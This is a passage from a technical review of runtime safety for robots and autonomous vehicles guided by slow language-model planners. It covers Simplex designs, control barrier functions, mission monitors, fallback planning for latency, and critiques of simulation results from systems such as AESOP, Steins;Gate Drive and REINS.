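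The decision module in a Simplex system usually takes control earlier than it needs to, because engineers can often prove recovery for only part of the true recoverable region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this problem by using several verified controllers instead of one. They compute each controller's recoverable region in advance for a range of conditions. While the robot is moving, the decision module assembles the region that applies to the current conditions and can also switch between verified controllers to recover faster.

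The team tested this on a wheeled robot following a path, with a learned controller in the untrusted role. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Checks can run this fast because engineers do most of the work at design time, but they have to repeat it for each new machine and task.

#### Missed obstacles and needless stops

A verified controller is of little use if the system doesn't know that there is something to avoid. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a lidar (laser-ranging) detector backs up a neural network that may miss obstacles. The detector is simple enough to analyse, and it will find any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

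y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection algorithm. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and because it has no information about lanes, it may stop for an object beside the car's path.

The new design lets the two layers exchange information. The neural network supplies lane positions, so the safety layer can merely release the throttle for an object in the next lane. The safety layer also sends the planner the location of an obstacle the planner missed, so that it can look for a safe path. If the new path fails the check too, the safety layer brakes.

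Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator. They replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so the car behaved as if it had missed the obstacle, and ran each case ten times. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car completed one run under Perception Simplex and seven with the lane information. With the obstacle in its own lane, the unprotected car crashed every time. Both safety designs prevented every crash in that case, but the car never finished the route under either one.

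A separate test in nuPlan let the planner revise its path, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The car succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car entered the braking zone. With the car moving at 20 m/s, a language model that takes 2 s to answer would have to receive the obstacle's position at least 40 m before that zone, so faster planning software would probably have to revise the path.

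Bansal and colleagues also prove that the safety layer must not use the output of any component on which the obstacle detector it monitors depends, because one fault could then mislead both. It may use lane positions, because the detector does not depend on them. For the same reason, a monitor for Chen and colleagues' cloud planner should not check directives against the scene summary that the planner uses. If the summary omitted a pedestrian, both would miss that pedestrian.

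### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the untrusted command completely. Engineers who want a smaller correction often build a safety filter from a control barrier function (CBF). *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, describes safety as the "dual" of stability. Safety requires that a machine never leave a permitted set of states, whereas stability requires that it approach a desired state.

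Engineers describe the permitted set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts only commands for which

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer the machine gets, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the acceptable commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the request. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this as minimising ½‖u − u_d‖², where u_d is the requested command.

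Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a wall 1.5 m away and must keep a margin of 0.5 m. If d is its distance from the wall, then

h = d − 0.5 = 1.0 m

The distance shrinks at the robot's speed u, so ḣ = −u. Substituting this into the condition gives −u ≥ −αh, or

u ≤ αh

With α = 1 per second, the limit is 1.0 m/s. The filter reduces a planner request for 2 m/s to 1.0 m/s and passes a request for 0.6 m/s unchanged. The limit falls as the robot approaches the wall.

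| Distance from wall | h | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

In this model the robot never enters the margin, whatever speed the planner requests. α determines how early the filter acts. At 1.5 m, the filter would let the robot approach at up to 2 m/s with α = 2 per second, and at up to 0.5 m/s with α = 0.5 per second.

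The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is already moving at 2 m/s and can brake at only 1 m/s². It then needs 2 m to stop, so even with full braking from 1.5 m it hits the wall at 1 m/s. To prevent this, the safe set has to account for the braking distance:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/2

where v is the current speed and the braking rate is 1 m/s². This filter would start full braking no later than 2.5 m from the wall. At 1.5 m, h is already −1 and no available command can satisfy the condition.

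In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this kind of conflict between safety conditions and the limits of motors or brakes. For machines with linear equations of motion, they derive tests that show in advance whether the filter will always have a command to choose. Many robots and vehicles have nonlinear equations. For these machines, constructing a valid CBF that respects such limits is still an open problem, according to Jäger and colleagues.

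A working filter can also create new problems. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filters that bring a machine to rest in the wrong place or make it repeat the same movement indefinitely. For example, if a robot's target is directly behind a pillar, the filter may cancel its forward motion and leave it standing in front of the pillar. The robot is safe but needs a different route, so the system should call the planner again after a long stop. Jäger and colleagues add that a filter may switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out motors.

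### What every guarantee assumes

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime safety. When they labelled the assumptions by subject, modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%. They conclude that accurate sensing is an unstated assumption in many analyses. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states, which would exclude a robot that is already moving too fast.

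The guarantees for Simplex and for CBF filters both hold only if four assumptions are true. The example of the robot near the wall shows how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The sensors are correct and up to date | The wall is glass and the sensor reports 2.5 m instead of 1.5 m, so the filter permits 2 m/s |
| The model of motion is correct | The floor is wet and the robot brakes at half the expected rate |
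| Someone has defined the right safe set | The set excludes the wall but not an open stairwell beside it |
| A safe fallback is still reachable | The robot is already too fast to stop before the wall |

The proof by Bansal and colleagues explicitly assumes working sensors and brakes, a correct safety check, and a starting state from which a safe action exists. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. That assumption suits a motorway with a central barrier, but the proof does not cover a child crossing a street.

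When the planner is slow, a fallback that is available when it starts may be gone by the time it answers. AESOP, which combines a slow language model with MPC, has a theorem about keeping fallbacks available during that wait. Stopping may also be an unsafe fallback, for instance on a level crossing.

#### Why a semantic hazard escapes the proof

Suppose a drone's filter defines h by the drone's descent speed and distance from solid objects. If the landing pad is on fire but flat, clear and in the expected place, h stays positive all the way down and the drone lands in the fire, even though every step of the proof is correct. Perception Simplex has the same limitation, since its guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists but not what kind it is.

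The filter could prevent the landing if another component first represented the fire as a geometric constraint, such as a forbidden zone extending 5 m from the pad. Enforcing that zone is an ordinary control problem. Recognising the fire is harder, and if a VLM does it, the guarantee again depends on a model whose error has no known bound. Writing the safety rules in ordinary language does not remove this dependence, because a model still has to interpret them.

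Zheng and colleagues point out that the link between sensor measurements and the meaning of objects is often incomplete in open environments. They recommend that perception software report, along with a label such as "pedestrian", its evidence, its uncertainty, and the place and time for which the label is valid. When the software cannot identify an object, it should output "unknown" so that the controller can slow down instead of relying on a guess. This makes some perception failures visible, but not those in which the software reports high confidence in a wrong label.

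### When the vehicle is safe but the mission fails

A common objection to safety filters is that they can prevent collisions while the vehicle does the wrong thing. A delivery van might drive safely but never visit the clinic it was sent to. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that checks the mission as well as the driving.

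Their monitor receives a list of required checkpoints, a goal, any restricted areas and a fuel budget. When the planner proposes a command, the monitor predicts the vehicle's position and its progress through the mission over the next few steps. It rejects the command if any predicted step would break a driving limit, such as the minimum distance from other vehicles, or make the mission impossible. The fallback then keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

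Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, with a rule-based planner. They corrupted the planner's commands so that the vehicle would skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much of its budget. They used the same 108 runs for each method.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs with a restricted-area violation |
|---|---|---|---|
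| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules and driving safety, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The completion rates are uncertain by about 8 or 9 percentage points either way, so the improvement to 73% is clear. The zeros for the driving-only monitors are less informative, because those monitors lacked the mission rules. A better comparison is with the monitor that had the rules but checked only the present state. It detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run. The completion rate was still no higher than with no monitor, because by the time a rule was broken it was usually too late to recover.

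The length of the prediction mattered for the same reason. When the new monitor predicted one step ahead, it completed 52% of missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times. Predicting further ahead brought almost no additional benefit. On runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the prediction length. There were probably few of these runs, because their published completion rates are all multiples of one sixth.

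In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a learned driving policy replaced the rule-based planner, and adding the monitor raised the policy's completion rate from 28% to 75%. This suggests the method does not depend on one type of planner, though neither test used a language model.

In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor triggered the fallback but the vehicle did not recover. Slowing down in lane cannot take a vehicle back to a checkpoint it has passed. They conclude that the monitor needs stronger recovery control and a way to replan the mission. Driving safety also failed in 24 of the 30 runs, so a vehicle with a mission monitor still needs a reliable collision filter.

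The experiments answer the objection for missions that someone can write as checkpoints, areas and budgets. They do not address a planner that misunderstands the request. If a language model takes "the clinic entrance" to mean the loading dock and sets the dock as the goal, the monitor will reject any command that would prevent the van from reaching the dock.

### Are three layers of contracts necessary?

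Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single safeguard can ensure the safety of a language-model agent. They argue that any adequate design needs at least three separately certified layers.

Their layers communicate through assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract specifies what a layer requires from its surroundings and what it provides in return, and one layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

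The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's motion. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm with a CBF. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the layers report the problem back up to the planner, which revises the plan.

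The contracts give a formula for overall safety. Let p_U be the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p_O|U the probability that the operational guarantee holds given the first, and p_F|OU the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both. Then

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

With invented values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the product is about 0.94. If the true value of p_O|U were 0.94 instead of 0.98, the product would fall to about 0.90. Each layer checks something different, so the layers do not back each other up. For example, an excellent motion controller cannot compensate for a plan that sends the robot into the wrong room.

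#### Assessing the argument

The argument for three layers is based on when information becomes available. The request exists before the robot looks around, the state of the building is known only after it looks, and the path of its arm exists only once the arm moves. Bensalem and colleagues add three requirements. Permission must be decided before execution, without observations of the world, conditions must be checked against real observations, and motion must be checked as it happens. They show that any design with fewer than three stages either breaks a requirement or contains the three stages inside one component.

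The reasoning about timing is sound, and it is a good reason not to rely on one safeguard. A text filter cannot detect a resident who steps into the corridor ten minutes later, and a control barrier function (CBF) cannot check whether the caregiver has authority over Room 15.

The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues justify the rule about early permission by the fact that physical actions are often irreversible. That is a reason to check before the robot acts, but a robot could stand still, observe the building, and then check the request and the conditions together. This would break their rule without doing anything irreversible. If the robot's designers said the combined check works in stages, Bensalem and colleagues would count those stages as separate layers. The number three therefore follows largely from how they define a layer.

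Their division also splits semantic hazards between layers. The words of a request may be enough to show whether it is permitted, but the operational layer would have to detect that a landing pad is on fire. It can do so only if its designers included such conditions in the permitted operating domain and its perception software recognises them. The contract makes this responsibility explicit but does not make the recognition reliable. Zheng and colleagues, who also recommend contracts, are more cautious and say that contracts document assumptions and expected properties but are not guarantees by themselves.

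Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet supply dependable values for their formula. Each step of a language model's output depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that assume independent samples do not apply. Engineers must also estimate the probabilities again whenever they change the model. If several layers use the same language model, one fault can affect them all. The formula still holds, but engineers cannot multiply success rates measured separately for each layer.

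Bensalem and colleagues also restrict the design to agents whose planning horizon is longer than the time the checks take, and they leave the full analysis of latency to future work. The care robot can wait a few seconds before it sets off for Room 12. A car that replans while moving at 30 m/s would need to run some checks in parallel or keep a fallback ready until the checks finish.

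## Simulation experiments: waiting for the planner and calling it again

When a planner takes seconds to answer, the machine needs something safe to do while it waits and a rule for when to call the planner again. Simulation is well suited to studying both, because researchers can repeat the same dangerous moment hundreds of times and change only the delay. However, the delay has no effect on the result if the simulated world stops while the model is answering, as it does in several of the experiments below.

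### AESOP: keeping fallbacks within reach

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called AESOP. A fast detector checks whether the current scene is unusual. If it is, a slow language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and what the robot should do. Meanwhile, a model predictive controller (MPC) keeps the robot in a position to carry out several fallback plans.

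The detector relies on a record of scenes in which the robot worked normally. An embedding model converts the description of each scene into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. During operation, an object detector lists what the camera shows, and the embedding model converts that list into a new vector e. In the simplest version, the software then computes an anomaly score

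s = −max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

where the maximum is over all the stored vectors eᵢ. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a score near −1 means that the robot has met something very similar before. In most of the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the normal scenes fell below it.

Suppose the threshold is −0.90 (all numbers in this example are invented). A rooftop whose closest match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and raises no alarm. A burning rooftop whose closest match has a similarity of 0.85 scores −0.85, which is above the threshold, so the detector calls the language model.

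The language model reads a description of the scene and a list of possible interventions, such as landing in a field. It either picks one or lets the robot continue, since many unusual things are harmless. In one real drone flight, a keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the model correctly let the drone land.

#### Planning for an answer that has not arrived

At every step, the MPC controller plans a normal trajectory and a set of recovery trajectories. Each recovery trajectory ends in a different recovery region, a place where the robot can remain safely for as long as necessary. The recovery trajectories must all use the same commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take:

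uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k) for k = 0 to K

Here uⁱ and uʲ are the commands in any two of the recovery plans. All the recovery plans use the same commands for the first K steps and can differ after that, so the robot can start its recovery before its destination is chosen. The normal trajectory must also share its first command with the recovery plans, so that recovery is still possible after each step of normal flight.

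In the drone simulation, K was 1.5 s and each plan covered 4 s, so the drone had 2.5 s after the plans separated to reach one of the landing sites. When the detector raised an alarm, the drone usually slowed down and descended. The constraint produced this behaviour without explicit programming, because a slow drone can still reach more places than a fast one.

Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this arrangement. If the controller can find a valid set of plans at the start, then

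- the robot always stays within its limits on motion and commands,
- at least one recovery region is always reachable, and
- if the language model picks a region after an alarm, the robot reaches it within one planning horizon plus one step, and stays there.

The proof reuses old plans. If a valid plan exists now, the rest of that plan is still valid one step later, and the robot can extend it by staying in the recovery region. During the wait, the software shortens both K and the planning horizon by one at each step, so the plans that were valid when the alarm went off remain valid until the answer arrives.

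The theorem makes the usual assumptions of runtime assurance and also requires the language model's answer to arrive within K steps. It does not cover whether the detector detects the hazard or the model picks a sensible region.

#### The 500-scenario test

To measure the effect of planning for the delay, the team simulated 500 drone flights. Each flight started from a random position, and a dangerous anomaly appeared between 1 and 4 s in. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 m/s along each axis and had four possible landing sites. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached the site the language model chose.

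| Controller | What it did before the answer arrived | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | Continued towards the goal with no recovery plan | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC | Continued towards the goal, always with some recovery plan available | 23% |
| AESOP | Followed the part shared by all the recovery plans | 100% |

The 23% figure is the most informative because fallback-safe MPC seems sensible. The drone always had somewhere to land, but the available sites could change while it waited for the model. In one published example, two grassy fields were within reach when the detector raised the alarm. The drone flew on, and the controller switched to plans for a rooftop and a car park. The model then chose a field, but the drone could no longer reach it and crash-landed.

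The 100% result is less surprising, since it follows from the theorem whenever the answer arrives in time and the simulated drone moves as the controller's design assumes. It shows that the software does what the proof requires, but not that every landing decision was right, because the test accepted whichever site the language model chose. The drone did keep moving while it waited, so the comparison measures the harm from ignoring latency.

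### How long the planner really takes

The simulation used K = 1.5 s, which Sinha and colleagues took from published response times for GPT-4 in a chat format. When they timed their own pipeline for the hardware tests, GPT-4 with written reasoning took 18.88 s on average. That is more than four times the 4 s planning horizon, so the theorem would not have applied to the simulated drone with this model. At 1.5 m/s, the drone could travel 28 m during that wait, compared with just over 2 m in 1.5 s.

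For the real flights, the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.10 s on average to answer. They sent it 500 test queries and set K to 4.3 s, because 95% of the answers arrived within that time. No answer was late during the flights, but at the rate in the timing test about one in 20 would be. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the robot should do when an answer is late. The controller could take a default recovery plan, since all the plans are still available at the end of the K steps.

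The faster model was also less accurate. In a text-based test with unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning chose a fallback for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 with written reasoning did so for 89% and 10%, respectively. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 chose a fallback for only 65% of the dangerous ones. Designers must therefore choose between a longer K, which makes the robot more cautious during each wait, and a worse decision when the wait ends.

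Newer models can answer much faster. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, measured how long five models took to choose a driving action. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.97 s, Qwen3-235B 1.86 s and Claude Haiku 4.5 2.05 s. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, report that GPT-4o took 1.58 s to propose a driving rule, with 95% of calls finishing within 2.94 s. A K of 1.5 s, which was optimistic in 2024, would now be long enough for an average call to the fastest of these models.

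However, much of the improvement comes from shorter answers. GPT-5.4 mini wrote about 30 tokens (word fragments) per decision. DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote about 1,370 and took 20.31 s, slightly longer than GPT-4 took in 2024. The prompts differed between the studies, so these times are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a planner that reasons at length before answering can still take around 20 s.

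### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

Another way to deal with the wait is to do the slow reasoning in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP. AESOP's engineers defined the recovery regions by hand, which Ganai and colleagues consider impractical in open environments where a robot could meet a vast range of hazards.

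While a FORTRESS drone flies normally, a VLM searches its camera images for places that match a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and the software saves their coordinates. A reasoning model also lists types of failure, such as being near a person or exposed to high temperatures. When a monitor raises an alarm, a conventional route planner looks for a path to one of the saved places. It uses fast embedding comparisons to avoid any spot whose description is unusually close to a listed failure, so the drone doesn't have to wait for a language model after the alarm.

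The team tested the embedding comparisons on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The best embedding model recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and passed 98% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted on the spot, recognised all the unsafe descriptions but passed only 70% of the safe ones. The embedding method, prepared in advance, had a slightly higher average of the two rates (90% against 85%) but missed more hazards.

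The results depended heavily on the embedding model. Two others recognised only 51% and 59% of the unsafe descriptions from the same robot, though each was the best on a different dataset. Engineers would need examples from their own robot's surroundings to know which to use. A saved landing place can also go out of date, for instance if people walk onto the roof after the VLM has chosen it. The fast check offers some protection because it uses a current description of the surroundings.

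### Steins;Gate Drive: plans that expire

AESOP uses the language model to handle emergencies. Steins;Gate Drive, by Qiu and Schotten, uses it for ordinary driving decisions and attaches conditions to each one so that fast software can detect when the decision is out of date.

The software first works out what would happen over the next few seconds if the car took each available action, such as changing lane or slowing down. It then creates harder versions, in which a nearby vehicle brakes or cuts in, or a lane turns out to be blocked. The language model picks one of these futures from a shortlist. Its choice becomes a "forecast" with these main parts:

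- an action, such as a change to the left lane
- a horizon H, after which the forecast expires
- validity conditions, which must stay true, such as a gap of at least 12 m ahead
- abort conditions, which must stay false, such as a time to collision below 2 s
- a fallback action.

At each step, fast software checks the forecast against the current traffic. The forecast becomes invalid if its horizon has passed, a validity condition fails, an abort condition becomes true, or a "drift score" exceeds a threshold. The drift score measures how much the gap, the time to collision and the lane differ from the forecast. When the forecast is invalid, the car takes the fallback action and the software requests a new forecast from the planner. While the forecast remains valid, a second language-model call determines how to apply it to the live scene.

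The planner's choices depended heavily on how the software presented the options. GPT-5.4 mini chose one of the harder futures 87% of the time when the shortlist included every type of future and the prompt included an instruction to treat them as equal evidence. It did so 3% of the time with the default shortlist and no such instruction. A valid forecast may therefore depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the traffic.

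#### Effective lag

Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit of reusing a forecast with a quantity they call effective lag:

effective lag = selection time + decision time − H

Selection time is how long the planner's first call takes to choose a future, and decision time is how long its second call takes. The effective lag is the sum of these times minus the horizon H, which is how long the car can use the forecast. If both calls together take 4 s and H is 4 s, the effective lag is zero. The experiments tested five horizons with GPT-5.4 mini. Adding H back to each published lag gives the total time the calls took.

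| Horizon H | Time for both calls | Effective lag | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.07 s | +3.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | 3.97 s | +1.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | 3.99 s | −0.01 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | 4.02 s | −3.98 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | 4.21 s | −7.79 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls always took about 4 s, so the break-even point near H = 4 s follows from the subtraction. The formula is useful for scheduling because it shows whether a forecast lasts long enough to cover the next pair of calls, but it does not show whether the forecast is still good. A negative lag is associated with older information. On a real road, a forecast with a 12 s horizon could be up to 16 s old when it expired, counting the time the planner took to produce it.

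The car's speed fell gradually as H increased to 8 s and sharply beyond that, which Qiu and Schotten attribute to outdated forecasts that led to cautious driving. The second call has to respond to live traffic, and subtracting H from its duration does not make it finish any sooner.

#### Do the conditions keep the car safe?

The car had no collisions at any horizon. It also had none when Qiu and Schotten disabled the drift score, so they conclude that the validity and abort conditions keep the car safe and that the drift score only affects how often the system calls the planner.

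Each condition had only ten runs of 20 simulated seconds, so even with no collisions, the 95% confidence interval allows a collision rate of up to 28%. The sweeps also varied the horizon, the types of future, the length of the shortlist and the drift threshold, but never removed the validity and abort conditions, so the runs don't show what would have happened without them.

The baselines are a stronger reason for doubt. In the "reactive" baseline, a language model chose each action directly, with no forecast or conditions. All five models also avoided collisions this way, so the traffic was apparently easy enough that they didn't need the conditions to do so.

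In another baseline, the car replayed each forecast under the same conditions but without the second language-model call. With Qwen3-235B, one run in ten ended in a collision, so the conditions alone were not enough to prevent every collision. With Llama-3.2-3B, the published collision-free rate, completion rate and mean speed were all zero, so those runs may have failed in some other way. Qiu and Schotten say that their results do not show the system to be safer than reactive driving.

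#### Did the traffic wait?

The reactive results also show that the simulator must have paused the traffic while the model computed each decision. DeepSeek-v4-flash took 20.31 s per decision, yet its car averaged 81 km/h without a collision. Each run lasted 20 simulated seconds and contained 20 decisions, so if the traffic had kept moving, the run would have ended before the first answer arrived.

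This limits what the horizon test can show. The car kept using each forecast for up to 12 simulated seconds, so the drop in speed is evidence about old plans. But the 4 s that the calls took never affected the car. The effective lag was calculated from measured call times, and no simulated car drove with it. Liu and colleagues' scheduling experiment is a better test of latency in this respect because it deliberately delayed the model's answers.

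### REINS: storing answers for reuse

A system can also reduce waiting by reusing the planner's output from similar situations. REINS, by Cui and colleagues, stores the language model's advice as short driving rules and calls the model only when no stored rule fits the scene well.

The process has three stages, called grounding, verification and consolidation. Suppose a car is 25 m behind another and the language model advises keeping a safe distance. Grounding turns this advice into conditions the car can measure. Under one stored rule, the car slows down if the time to collision is below 3.5 s and the gap is below 40 m. If the car is closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 s, so the rule applies. The language model proposes the form of the rule, and the software sets most of the thresholds from driving data.

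Proposed rules are checked against a learned traffic model's prediction of the next five steps, or one second. A rule passes if its conditions hold throughout the prediction. In the published formula, these are the conditions that trigger the rule, so a rule for braking when the time to collision is below 2 s would pass only if the time to collision stayed below 2 s while the car braked. A safety check should require the opposite. The software may apply the test differently. It also makes a separate prediction before each action and penalises actions that lead to a short time to collision.

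Consolidation saves the accepted rules in a database, where the car can look them up in under a millisecond. If a proposal fails, the car uses the best action from the rules it already has. If it has none, it takes the action with the longest predicted time to collision and alerts a person to take over.

#### Fewer calls and fewer collisions

Cui and colleagues ran REINS for 1,000 episodes of simulated motorway driving, each lasting 20 s in deliberately difficult traffic. REINS started with 88 rules.

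| After episode | Stored rules | Steps that needed a model call | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 113 | 70.0% | 7.05% |
| 500 | 127 | 48.4% | 6.11% |
| 750 | 138 | 25.0% | 5.83% |
| 1,000 | 145 | 12.8% | 5.67% |
| 1,000, with no new rules | 88 | none | 9.63% |

The call rates are averages over the preceding 250 episodes. The difference from the last row, about 4 percentage points over 1,000 episodes, is unlikely to be chance. The best of the eight other planners tested had collisions in 12.83% of episodes. Replacing the learned traffic model with one that assumed constant speeds raised REINS's collision rate to 8.47%, so the quality of the predictions matters. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that none of these rates would be acceptable on a real road.

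About 39,000 model calls produced only 57 new rules. Verification rejected 18.0% of the proposals and another 2.1% had the wrong format, but most of the accepted ones duplicated rules already in the database. The system therefore made many slow calls that added nothing new. A manual review found 54 of the 57 new rules consistent with driving guidelines and the other three too specific to be useful.

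The savings also depend on familiar surroundings. When REINS started the motorway test with rules learned from recorded drives on real roads, it needed the model on 86.2% of steps in the first 250 episodes and had a collision rate of 11.84%. After 1,000 episodes, these figures had fallen to 14.9% and 6.21%.

#### The planning time leaves out the model

Cui and colleagues report a planning time of 1.9 to 4.6 ms per step, excluding the language-model calls. They state in their appendix that they paused simulation time while the model answered. Obtaining and storing a new rule took 1.59 s on average and finished within 2.96 s in 95% of cases. The comparisons with other planners have the same limitation. One of those planners used GPT-4o at every step, but its listed planning time is 5.9 ms, which cannot include a call that takes more than a second.

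On a real road, the car would use its fallback, which takes 2.6 ms to compute, while the model worked in the background. At five steps per second, the new rule would arrive about eight steps late. The published collision rates come from runs in which each new rule arrived in time for the current step. With delayed rules, the collision rate might fall between the 5.67% for the full system and the 9.63% for the version that never added rules, but the team did not test this.

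Even the final call rate is high for real-time use. If 12.8% of steps need a call and the car takes five steps a second, it needs a call every 1.6 s on average. Each call takes about that long, so a single model would be busy almost continuously. In the first 250 episodes, the car needed 3.5 calls per second, far more than one model could answer one at a time.

### Which trigger works best?

These systems call the planner for different reasons, and each trigger can fire when nothing has changed or miss a change that matters.

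| Trigger | When the system calls the planner | Typical false alarm | Typical missed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | After a set number of steps | The road is empty and the advice stays the same | A child runs out just after a call |
| Anomaly | The scene differs from past normal ones | A harmless object that the robot has not seen before | A hazard that looks much like an ordinary scene |
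| Expiry | The plan's time runs out or one of its conditions fails | The gap closes briefly although the plan is still good | A hazard that none of the conditions mention |

#### Fixed intervals

*ASSCG* provides the best evidence on fixed intervals between calls, from a set of difficult scenes in the nuPlan simulator. With the slow model running on every frame, the car scored 65.00 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort. Cutting the calls by 80%, to one every five frames, lowered the score only to 64.27.

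The team tried different intervals between calls to the slow model on 14 types of scene. The best interval varied by type of scene, from one frame to 50 frames (5 s). In one type, the car did best without the slow model.

The team then trained a small network to choose at each frame whether to call the slow model, reuse its last advice or ignore that advice. The network's inputs are a summary of the scene, the scene's similarity to the stored advice, and the time since the last call. It called the slow model on 19% of frames, about as often as the five-frame schedule, but the car scored higher, at 67.28. Without the option to ignore advice, the car scored 66.71. Most of the improvement over the fixed schedule therefore came from better timing, and a smaller part from discarding bad advice.

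This experiment again leaves out much of the effect of latency. The simulator ran at 10 frames per second, which allows 0.1 s per frame, but even the improved system needed 0.32 s per frame on average. It would have to run about three times faster to drive in real time.

#### Anomaly triggers

An anomaly trigger can respond to sudden changes and needs few calls to the planner in familiar surroundings. Its usefulness depends on the detector's error rates, which Sinha and colleagues measured in the CARLA driving simulator. The hazards were a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. Mistral and MPNet are embedding models that take a list of objects as input, while CLIP takes the image itself.

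| Detector | Routes | Hazards detected | Normal scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Familiar | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral | Familiar | 95% | 5% |
| Mistral | New | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP | Familiar | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP | New | 99% | 57% |

On new routes, CLIP flagged more than half of the normal scenes, apparently because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery as well as unfamiliar situations. Mistral did better, but its results depended on object lists that the team had corrected by hand. When Mistral used the object detector's uncorrected output, which was often wrong on simulated images, its average accuracy was at most 70%. Mistral also took 0.32 s per scene on the drone's computer, compared with 0.028 s for MPNet. Mistral, the more accurate of the two, was therefore too slow to run at every step of a 10 Hz controller.

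At ten checks a second, even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every two seconds on average, and with K = 4.3 s the robot would hardly ever finish waiting. In practice, successive images are similar, so false alarms would come in groups with quiet periods between them. Sinha and colleagues suggest teaching the detector to ignore anomalies that the language model has already judged harmless.

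Missed hazards also accumulate across the two stages. Suppose the detector notices 95% of hazards and the language model acts on 89% of those, using the best rates from two different tests. The robot would respond to about 85% of hazards (0.95 × 0.89), and the theorem guarantees a safe recovery only in those cases.

#### Expiry triggers

An expiry trigger doesn't need a model of what is normal, and people can read its conditions afterwards to see why a plan ended. Like the triggers in Liu and colleagues' driving scripts, it covers only listed events. The conditions in Steins;Gate Drive can refer only to the gap ahead, the time to collision and the drift score, and a worker waving traffic out of a lane might change none of these.

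Qiu and Schotten varied the trigger's drift threshold from strict to disabled, and mean speed stayed between 69.8 and 73.3 km/h with no clear pattern. The traffic was too easy to show how sensitive the trigger should be, since disabling it worked as well as a strict setting.

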